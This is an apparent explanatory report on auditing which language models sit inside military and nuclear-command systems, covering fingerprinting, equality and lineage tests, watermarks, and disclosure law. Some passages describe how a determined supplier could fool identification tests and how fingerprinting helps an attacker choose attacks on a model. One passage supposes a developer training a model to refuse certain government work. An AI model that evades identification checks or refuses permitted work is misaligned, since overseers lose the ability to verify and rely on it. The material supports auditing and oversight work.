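Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An auditor could use the same arithmetic on two separate searches for a model.

Suppose contractors declare 80 systems that contain Claude. A technical team then searches independently and finds 60 systems, including 48 (60 per cent) of the declared ones. If the team is equally good at finding undeclared systems, its 60 are also 60 per cent of the real total, which must be about 100. The two lists together contain 92 different systems, so about eight are on neither list.

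If only 30 systems had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 160. Together, the two searches would have found 110 of them and missed about 50. A small overlap therefore suggests that each search missed many systems, even if it produced a long list.

The method assumes that the two searches miss different systems. Both searches would probably miss a system on a closed network if the contractor running it didn't know what its supplier had used, so the true total would be higher than the estimate. For nuclear command, the estimate would be a minimum at best. There is no public sign that the Pentagon made such a comparison, though the contractors' written statements would give it one of the two lists.

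### Bills of materials

The Pentagon could have answered much of this from a database if its suppliers had listed what was in their products. A software bill of materials is such a list in machine-readable form, with each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, a company with good lists can look up the affected products instead of asking every team.

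An ordinary software list may contain only indirect signs of a language model. If a product sends requests to Claude over a network, the list might include the small program that makes the connection, but not the model that answers. An AI bill of materials would add the model's name, version and developer, who hosts it, and which earlier model it came from. For ChatBIT, the Chinese military model, that earlier model would be Meta's LLaMA-13B. The list could also include a hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the model's files. The hash changes if anyone alters the files, so customers could check that the copy on a closed network is the one they approved. The two main formats for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for AI models.

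Few buyers insist on even ordinary software lists. After a 2021 executive order, the White House issued guidance that let American agencies ask their suppliers for these lists, but it withdrew the guidance in January 2026 and left the choice to each agency. In 2024, the US Army adopted a policy of asking for them in most new software contracts. American regulators require them for medical devices that connect to networks. The European Union will require them for most digital products from December 2027, but not for products made solely for defence or national security. None of these rules clearly requires a supplier to name the language model in its product.

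A bill of materials normally goes to the customer and stays confidential, since an attacker could use it to look for weak components. So it would help the Pentagon much more than it would help a journalist or a developer. Its completeness also depends on every supplier down the chain. If a small firm leaves the model out of its list, the main contractor will unknowingly pass on the omission. And if a model was trained on another model's answers, the list won't name that other model unless the maker chooses to disclose it.

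Perfect lists would have helped contractors find Claude faster in 2026, but they would not have shortened the work of replacing it. TechNet and the other trade associations told the court that replacement would in some cases take at least six months of development.

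## Can technical tests show which model is inside a system?

A supplier's list of components can be wrong, by mistake or on purpose, so an investigator may want to test the model itself. In published trials, such tests often identify the right model more than nine times in ten. Anyone who can type questions into a product can run some of them, but stronger tests require a copy of the model's weights or a developer who marked the model before releasing it.

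### Why a model's name for itself is weak evidence

The obvious test is to ask the product which model it uses. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that only a small subset of models could correctly give their own name or origin, and most of those gave only the family, such as Llama, and not the version. Others gave plausible wrong answers. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and another model, SOLAR, identified itself as GPT-3. This usually happens because a developer has trained its model on text generated by another company's model, including sentences that identify that model. An integrator's standing instructions can also give the model a product name, which it will repeat when asked.

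A wrong answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" was one of their better questions, because different models make different mistakes when answering it.

### Fingerprinting with questions and answers

Model fingerprinting combines many such habits to identify the model behind an application. To develop LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications that used 42 model versions, with varying hidden instructions and settings, and sent each application the same eight questions. Some were about the model itself, some were requests that most models refuse, and some mixed several languages. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise each model from its answers, then tested it on applications whose instructions had not been used in training.

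LLMmap named the right version 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight questions and about 90 per cent with three. It could also recognise a model it had not been trained on, once someone had added a sample of that model's answers to its database, but accuracy fell to 81.2 per cent. It did worst on a large Llama 3 model, which it sometimes confused with another company's adapted version of the same model. An inspector could accept that mistake, since the answer still identifies the right model family.

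Later work found a weakness in asking every product the same questions. A medical assistant may refuse a question about programming, and long hidden instructions can influence an answer more than the question does. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) therefore uses questions about whatever the product is for. It puts the same questions to a set of candidate models, and also has them continue the product's answers and respond to follow-up questions. The candidate whose responses are most similar to the product's is the best match. The method is based partly on the idea that a model assigns unusually high probability to its own writing. In a test using 50 answers from each of four models, each model generally gave the highest probability to its own answers.

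In a trial with 27 candidate models and 18 sets of hidden instructions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6 per cent of the time and in the top three 90.3 per cent. The baseline method ranked it first only about 48 per cent of the time. LLMmap's figure of 95 per cent is therefore probably too high for a specialised product with long instructions.

*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) identifies models by their preferences rather than their writing style. When asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red every time and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time. The method records how often each candidate model picks each option on a set of multiple-choice questions, then calculates which candidate was most likely to have produced the answers given by the system being tested. Suppose one model picks blue 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. A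 single "blue" multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 4.5, and three equally informative answers together multiply them by about 91.

Yan and colleagues identified 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0 per cent using ten questions. They also tested four AI agents, each running on seven different models, and reached 99.7 per cent with 30 answers. They designed the method from the point of view of someone running a hostile website, who could identify the visiting model and then choose a suitable attack. An adversary who could get questions to a military tool could use fingerprinting in the same way.

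These percentages assume that the right model is among the candidates. If it isn't, a simple classifier will name whichever candidate is closest. Pasquini and colleagues added a check for unfamiliar models, and it was right a little over 82 per cent of the time. An inspector would have to allow for this problem with a secret government model or a newly released one.

Fingerprinting also does not cover the integrator's instructions, which can greatly change a product's behaviour. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the separate problem of deciding whether two conversations come from the same combination of model and instructions. An inspector could use such a method to find out whether a contractor had changed a tool since the last visit.

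### Testing whether two systems run the same model

Often the contract names a model, and the inspector only needs to know whether the product uses it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the product and a trusted reference copy are equally likely to give any particular answer to a given prompt.

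The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both systems and compares them in pairs. In the version that worked best, two answers to the same prompt are similar if they have the same characters or word pieces in many of the same positions. The distance between the two sets of answers is then:

distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

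If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If answers match in 30 per cent of positions within each set but only 25 per cent between the sets, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.25), or 0.10.

Two sets of answers from the same model will differ somewhat by chance, so the tester needs a threshold for the distance. To set it, the tester draws two sets of answers from the reference copy, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this many times (1,000 in the main experiments). The threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of these distances exceed. A product that runs exactly the right model will therefore fail about one test in 20.

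Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models that they had altered. Some were quantized (their weights were stored less precisely to save memory), and others had a watermark added to their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. Detecting a completely different model was easier. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some between closely related Llama models, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

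They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter threshold of 1 per cent. Eleven failed, and no test cost more than a dollar. A failure doesn't prove that the company used another model, because quantization or a software error can also cause one. But some of the differences were as large as those between Llama and an entirely different model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a good fingerprint stays the same when somebody adapts a model, while a good equality test detects even a small change. The paper's test takes one answer per prompt from the product and, according to *DiFR* (2025), typically compares it with 100 from a reference copy. If the models are the same, the product's answers should be spread evenly through the reference answers when ranked from most to least probable. *AgentProv*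 (2026) applies the distance used by Gao and colleagues to an agent's choice of tools, which would suit a product that takes actions instead of writing text.

### A trial of both methods

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used LLMmap and Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to well-known models. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who built ChatBIT.) They tested 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. Two services sold as GPT-5, for example, gave answers that looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model.

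Nobody outside the resellers knows which models those services ran, so the researchers also set up six services of their own. Three ran the advertised model and three secretly ran a different one.

| Method | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

These are probably the most useful error rates for an inspector, though they come from only three kinds of substitution. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim about a model's identity but does not prove it.

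Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why confirming a model's identity isn't enough. The fingerprint matched the advertised model at all three resellers, but accuracy on questions from a medical licensing exam fell from about 84 per cent on Google's own service to about 37 per cent at the resellers. An inspector who checked only the fingerprint would have approved the services without noticing this drop. The researchers could not establish its cause.

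### Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights

An inspector who has the weights of both models can test whether one descends from the other, without asking either one any questions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the two models started training from separate sets of random numbers.

A language model contains thousands of small computing units in each layer. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 17 in one model would resemble unit 17 in a separately trained model only by chance. Further training changes the numbers but normally leaves each unit in its place, so unit 17 in an adapted model still resembles unit 17 in the original. The test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. It also calculates a p-value, the probability of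 agreement at least this close if the models were unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models in 210 pairs, 69 of which were related. Their test classified every pair correctly, and the p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. It identified a descendant of Llama 2 even though its makers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used for the original. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different starting numbers, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

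That last result also points to a limitation. The test would have linked ChatBIT to Meta's LLaMA, but it would not link a distilled model to its teacher, because the distilled model has its own starting numbers.

Newer studies use larger and more varied collections of adapted models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compares methods on LeafBench, which has 149 variants of seven base models, including merged models, distilled models and some with different hidden instructions. *SELF* (2025) tests a weight-based method on 65 models from LeafBench. With the threshold set to mistake 1 per cent of unrelated models for relatives, the method detected 97.9 per cent of the real relatives, against 88.8 and 62.7 per cent for two older methods. Its main failure was on a model that contained only a small amount of the base model, and whether such a model counts as a descendant is partly a matter of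 definition.

If the host won't release the product's weights, an inspector can test for behaviour inherited from a known base model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how to construct unusual prompts that make a base model favour one word over another, then tries them on models that may derive from it. For one Llama 3 model, the test collection includes 114 adapted or quantized versions and 579 unrelated models.

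### Marks that a developer plants in advance

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it, before release, to give particular answers to secret questions. Pasquini and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. The developer can later put the questions to a suspect product and check the answers. If a model without this training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to each question, and the questions are independent, its chance of giving the planted answers to three questions is one in a billion. A missing answer is weaker evidence, because the integrator's changes to the model may have removed the planted answer.

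The planted answer is part of the weights, so copying the model files copies it too, even onto an air-gapped system. The developer still can't type the questions into a classified system, but it could give them to an official who can.

A text watermark instead marks what the model writes. In a common version, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to split the possible next words in half, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of the halves. A reader wouldn't notice, but somebody with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be favoured, give or take 7. Ordinary text would reach 140 by chance less than one time in a million.

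Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a 20-word alert, 14 favoured words would be the same 70 per cent, but text without a watermark would contain at least that many about 6 per cent of the time. The host's software usually adds the watermark, so a government that runs the model on its own machines could leave it out.

A watermark could help someone who has a document but no access to the system, such as a journalist with a leaked assessment. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) uses the term passive fingerprinting for cases where the investigator sees a model's output but cannot choose the questions. Without a watermark and its key, the journalist would have to rely on the style of the text, and analysts may have rewritten the text.

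### An inspector and a planning tool

An integrator might supply a planning tool on a classified network and declare that it uses a particular open-weight model. Because the network is classified, the model's developer and other outsiders can't query the tool, so only an inspector with the right clearance or the government's own staff can run the tests.

The inspector should start with the weights. If their hash matches the approved version's, no statistical test is needed. If it differs, perhaps because the integrator has adapted the model, the inspector can run a lineage test against the declared model and other likely ancestors. The developer of a closed model may refuse to let anyone copy the weights, because they are among its most valuable assets. The inspector would then have to rely on the model's answers to test questions.

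The tool might answer only questions about planning, so the inspector would write planning questions about an invented exercise. The inspector must also put the same questions to reference copies of the candidate models. Those copies probably have to run inside the classified network, since the tool's answers may be classified. Running them there is fairly easy for open-weight models but requires the cooperation of a developer or cloud company for closed ones. For an equality test, the inspector would also have to get the tool's standing instructions and settings from the integrator and apply them to the reference copy.

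| Method | What the inspector needs | What a positive result means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | Answers from the tool and from many candidates | The tool most resembles this candidate | A model that isn't among the candidates |
| Equality test | Answers from the tool and from one reference copy | The tool differs from the reference | A swap for a close relative |
| Lineage test | Both sets of weights | The models share trained weights | Distillation |
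| Planted answer | The developer's secret questions | The tool contains the marked model or a descendant | Any unmarked model |
| Text watermark | A long sample of text and the key | Marked software wrote the text | Short texts |

Even good tests need follow-up when most tools use the model they were declared to use. Suppose the inspector checks 200 tools, and ten of them use a different model from the one declared. At the error rates from the trial by Zhang and colleagues, fingerprinting would flag nine or ten of those, plus about six of the other 190. An equality test on all the flagged tools would probably clear the six flagged by mistake, but it would also clear about two of the tools that use an undeclared model. These estimates assume that the two methods' errors are independent, which they may not be.

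A determined supplier could also defeat these tests. When Pasquini and colleagues assumed that a product's owner knew which kinds of question to expect, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, though different questions restored most of it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a disguised model can fool their main test. They developed a second test that is harder to fool but lacks the same mathematical guarantee. A clean result is therefore more reassuring when the supplier has no reason to hide anything. It also applies only to the day of the test, since the integrator could install another model later.

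Even if every test confirms that the tool contains the declared model, the inspector still won't know whether planners use it to correct spelling, summarise intelligence or rank strike options, because the weights are the same in each case. To find out, the inspector would need the tool's logs and the documents its answers went into.

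## Who is required to know, and who could be told?

None of the main public rules on military AI requires a government to tell a developer that its model is being used in nuclear command. Several require or promise that a human will make the decision to launch, but a government could meet that condition while using a model to summarise intelligence. Nearly all the people who can check compliance work for the government concerned.

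### American law

Congress sets much of US military policy in a yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2025 contains the most direct statement on AI and nuclear command to become law. Section 1638, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions how the weapons function, how messages from command authorities are validated, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision takes "positive human actions". The section is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and requires no one to report anything. An AI tool that launched missiles by itself would plainly violate it, but one that left an important report out of a summary would not.

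The act for 2026 deals more with how the Pentagon buys and tests AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1533, which requires a Pentagon team to write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models. Section 6603 covers the use of publicly available models in classified settings and calls for testing standards. These provisions could help the Pentagon learn much more about its own models, but they do not single out nuclear command.

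The same act bans the Pentagon from using AI from certain companies and countries, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek. To enforce the ban, officials have to find out which models their contractors' products contain. So in practice, American law already gives officials a reason to check products for Chinese models, but not for American ones.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has clearly defined the phrase. Senior officials must review new autonomous weapons, but they would not have to review a program that condenses intelligence reports, because it isn't a weapon. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Speaking about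 drones and missile defence, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

Congress has considered going further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft act for 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed a similar ban in March, in a bill that her office summarises in *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. Her ban would have come closer to covering the advisory uses that commanders have described.

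The Senate draft would also require autonomous and AI-enabled systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House draft has a comparable programme for AI incidents, which covers development, procurement and operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Either could help the Pentagon notice that the same model had failed in two offices, but a developer would benefit only if the Pentagon passed the report on.

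Neither draft had become law by mid-November. The House rejected the terms for debating its version by 224 votes to 198, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate motion to move towards debate won 50 votes to 46 in July, but it needed 60. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future "uncertain and politically complicated", mainly because of disputes over total spending and the conflict with Iran.

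### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Under that wording, the only limits are those in the law, which sets very few on nuclear command. An office also has no reason to notify the supplier, even about work for STRATCOM.

OpenAI published part of its agreement for classified work at the end of February. The agreement allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes, except directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control and making other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval. These exceptions mostly restate the government's existing limits on itself. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and involve employees with security clearances. That could give it a better view of how its models are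 used than Anthropic had, though outsiders can't tell what those employees get to see. Google and xAI have reportedly also accepted all lawful purposes, and Google's agreement reportedly gives the company no veto over lawful operations. The full contracts are secret, so one of them could require the government to tell the company about sensitive uses.

A change in the law would alter all these contracts at once. If Congress enacted the Senate's ban, it would be illegal to let a model decide on a launch, and no company would have to negotiate an exception. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would also ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment and the use of AI to track or profile people in the United States. Those are roughly the two limits Anthropic tried to keep by contract. The Pentagon's main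 objection, that a private supplier should not set the limits, does not apply to Congress.

### Pledges between states and European law

The US–China statement of November 2024 affirms the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but not over the steps before that decision. The Trump administration made a wider promise in May 2026, saying it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

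Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have all endorsed some form of human control. Russia says that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes writing terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. An inspector would need both traceability and explainability to know whether a person had really made a decision. The Arms Control Association says that the major nuclear states are not discussing how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

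An earlier American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, is still formally in place, but the Irregular Warfare Center writes that it "appears to be receiving little attention".

The United Nations General Assembly has also passed resolutions on the subject. Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, prompted governments to submit their views, and Russia's remarks on traceability come from one of these submissions. A 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command calls for human control. These resolutions do not bind states, and no inspectors enforce them.

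The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, but exempts those used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It would therefore not cover a French nuclear command system. The act's separate rules for general-purpose models still apply to a developer that sells in Europe. Most developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, but those companies have no matching duty to report what they built.

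| Rule | Demands a human decision? | Demands disclosure of an integration? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, 2025 defence act | As policy, in carrying out a nuclear order | No | Congress, by asking |
| Section 1533, 2026 defence act | No | No, but sets standards for assessing models | A Pentagon team |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment over weapons | Only to Pentagon reviewers, for weapons | The Pentagon |
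| "Any lawful use" | No | No | The Pentagon, and courts if someone sues |
| OpenAI's published terms | Where law or policy already does | Not in the published part | The Pentagon, perhaps OpenAI's cleared staff |
| US–China statement, 2024 | For the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Each government checks itself |
| UN resolutions | They urge it | No | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Not for military systems | Not for military systems | Nobody, for military systems |
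| Senate draft for 2027, not law | Yes, for launch or detonation | Records and incidents, inside the Pentagon | Pentagon testers and Congress |

### Should a supplier have a right to know?

The developers' best argument for being told is that neither they nor nuclear operators have all the expertise needed. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A developer may know that its model handles contradictory reports badly, and a warning officer may know that such reports are normal in a crisis. Somebody has to put these two facts together before a crisis, but current rules do not require anyone to do so.

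Many developers also want to prevent uses they consider dangerous, and governments object to this. Elected leaders and commanders, not company executives, answer for the use of force. Governments have to keep secret which units they watch and how they would respond to an attack. They also don't want to depend on a supplier that might change its mind in the middle of a war. These are strong arguments against letting a company decide how its models are used, but weaker ones against telling it anything.

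Other industries offer precedents for both positions. Jet engine makers normally know which aircraft carry their engines and tell the operators when they find a crack in a part, while screw makers don't know where their screws end up, and hardly anyone thinks they should. Language models are sold as widely as screws, but their faults depend on the task, as an engine's do, and their makers know things about their training that no buyer can discover by inspection. The engine seems the closer comparison for a model that supplies information to a missile warning system, although engine makers don't expect to be consulted about which wars the aircraft fight in.

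The value of disclosure would depend on how good the government's own tests are. If they are thorough, the developer would mainly help by reporting faults it discovers after delivery, but if they are superficial, the developer's ignorance does much more harm. There are no public data on how many faults either side finds, so it is still reasonable to think that disclosure would add either a little or a lot.

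### Knowing about a use without being able to stop it

Whether a developer can stop a use it learns about depends largely on who hosts the model. Anthropic could have received a full list of users on the Pentagon's closed networks and still been unable to switch Claude off. A developer that provides the model through its own API can close an account the same day it objects to a use. A contract could require 90 days' notice, but the developer loses the ability altogether only when the model runs on somebody else's machines.

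A company also has slower ways to interfere. It can decline to renew the contract, withhold the next version, train that version to refuse certain work, or tell a newspaper. A government can protect itself against some of this by buying the right to run an installed version for several years, testing the next one before accepting it, and prosecuting people who leak classified information. It can't make a company remain a willing partner, although laws such as the Defense Production Act let it compel some cooperation. So during a crisis, and probably for a year or two, a company could know what its model does without being able to stop it. Over a decade that is hard to maintain, because a company that knows what its model does can always decide to leave the business.

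Alternatively, developers could send a government office a notice of each fault they find, with a test that reproduces it. The office would keep a secret register of every system that contains a language model, listing the model's exact version and the system's purpose. Suppose a notice concerns a version that drops the word "not" in translation. Forty systems on the register use that version. Six of them translate foreign reports, and one of the six supplies a missile-warning office. The government warns the operators of those six and tells the developer only that the notice has arrived.

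The developer learns nothing about the use and so gains no power over it. It also can't design tests for a task it doesn't know about, though the office could commission some without explaining why. The office might fit well within the National Nuclear Security Administration, which already leads part of the government's nuclear safety testing of advanced models. The register would be the hard part, judging by the Pentagon's long search for Claude.

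### Who would learn what

Most other arrangements also rely on somebody inside the government knowing where the models are. They differ in who else finds out.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the use | What the developer learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared company staff | A few employees, within their clearance | General lessons the government lets them take back | Months of vetting, and a place on secret projects |
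| Logs for an inspector general | Investigators | Nothing, unless a fault is passed on | Secure storage and skilled readers |
| Notice by category | A contact at the company | The kind of use and the model version | Keeping a register up to date |
| Independent auditors | The auditors and the department | Whatever the department releases | Clearances, test data, and a budget of their own |
| Reports to committees | Selected members of Congress and staff | Usually nothing | Yearly preparation and checking |
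| Risk framework | The Pentagon and nuclear agencies | Nothing by default | Realistic tests with real operators |
| Fail-safe review | The reviewers and senior officials | Nothing by default | A large secret study, repeated every few years |
| Agreement between states | Other governments, to an agreed extent | Nothing by default | Long negotiations, with secrets at risk |

The supplier's cleared employees could watch a model fail on real tasks and work out why, but governments would worry that they still think like company employees. A more serious problem may be that an engineer who learns that a warning office depends on the model can't tell the uncleared colleagues who train the next version. The arrangement works only if the government agrees in advance on what the engineer may say, such as "it overlooks the exception when twelve reports agree and one does not".

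An inspector general investigates a department from within, with some independence from its leaders. Claude Gov's unread risk scores show that a system can record its use without informing the developer. An investigator could learn far more from full logs. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. If 500 analysts each sent 100 requests a day, and each request with its documents and answer took up 80 kilobytes, the log would grow by 4 gigabytes a day, or about a terabyte in a working year.

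The main obstacle would be the time it takes to read the logs. If a system handles 50,000 requests a day, an investigator who checks one in every thousand, at ten minutes each, has a full day's work. If one answer in 10,000 leaves out something serious, there are five such answers every day, but the investigator will find one only about every 200 working days. Logs would therefore be much more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. Like a developer's logs, they would also be a target for spies.

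Notice by category could be as short as "version 4.2, missile warning, since March". A developer could test the model for that use without learning which office was involved. But even a category can reveal a secret programme, especially if the company has only one government customer that does such work. The government could delay the notice by six months or use a broader category such as "time-critical threat assessment". Either change would protect the secret better but help the developer less. This is the only one of these arrangements under which the developer would routinely learn something about the use. It is also the most likely to raise the Pentagon's fear that a developer could veto a use, so a workable version would probably need a clause that lets the government keep using the installed model even if the company objects.

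Independent auditors would need access that only the audited department can grant. The Pentagon's closest equivalent is its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who assesses whether systems work in realistic conditions. The Senate draft would give this office responsibility for autonomous weapons and military AI, but the Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. An outside firm might be more independent, though it might also rely on the department for future contracts.

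Congress could ask for a report listing each AI model in nuclear command, what it does and when it was last replaced. It already demands great detail about some nuclear programmes. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes how the 2026 act requires a yearly report on the B-21 bomber, with costs and milestones broken down into six-month steps, and has the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, check whether the report is good enough. But a department can report only what it knows, and a committee with few technical staff may not notice what is missing. Political interest seems likely to grow, as Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, have promised intense scrutiny of Pentagon contracts, according to The Legal 500.

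Staff can also report what official lists omit. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give them confidential and anonymous channels for reporting AI misuse and safety concerns, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The bill would also require new reviews of weapons when their AI changes significantly, which would catch some model replacements. But whistleblowers have to know that a model is involved, and people reading a summary may not know that a model helped produce it.

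### Reviews of the whole system

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard way for the government to assess AI before using it in the nuclear enterprise. Three Pentagon bodies, STRATCOM and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write the framework, and STRATCOM would apply it with the Pentagon's chief AI office. They would measure how often a model makes up information when working with realistic, possibly classified, data. They would also observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the model and its users together.

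This proposal would supply much of the official process that the 2025 workshop found missing. Testing tired operators is a particularly good idea, because many studies of automation bias use rested people who have nothing at stake. But everyone involved works for the government, and STRATCOM would be judging tools that it wants to use. The proposal also gives the developer no role, although the testers could add one. Adding AI specialists to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, would be cheaper, and the council can set up subcommittees without a change in the law.

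A fail-safe review looks at the system as a whole. In the act for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear weapons, command systems and attack warning, to prevent cyber attacks and other problems from leading to unauthorised or accidental use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to do such reviews regularly and to extend them to AI. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions earlier reviews may have relied on, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

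Such a review has the best chance of finding a hidden integration if reviewers trace information backwards from the president's briefing rather than start with a list of nuclear equipment. If they looked only at the systems named in the 2022 act, they would miss an intelligence office that had bought a summarising tool for general use. Their findings could also soon be out of date, because a contractor can replace a model the month after they leave. The public would probably see little of the result. A short unclassified statement of how many systems contained a language model, and how many of those the reviewers had not known about beforehand, would help show how good the government's records are while revealing little to an adversary.

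Reviews inside one country do not reassure another. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argued that states need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards. The main objection is verification. The Federation of American Scientists notes that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's nuclear weapons, and no government is likely to let foreigners inspect its warning software. States could begin with steps that do not require inspection, such as exchanging definitions, describing their review procedures, or agreeing to tell each other when an AI error has contributed to a false alarm. An adversary might lie about all of these, but shared definitions would at least make it clearer what each side had promised.

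### What open weights leave out of reach

A government that examines its own systems can cover an open-weight model at least as easily as any other. An inspector general can log its use, reviewers can find it, and testers have the advantage of holding the weights. But arrangements that involve the developer fail. Meta has no contract with someone who downloaded Llama from a third party, so it has no right to be notified and nowhere to send employees. It can publish a fault, but an adversary may then exploit it before a closed network receives the correction.

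None of these arrangements would cover a foreign military that has downloaded the model's weights. A developer can influence such uses only before it releases the weights, by testing the model for dangers it can foresee or by deciding not to release it. After release, only the government running a copy can know what it is used for.
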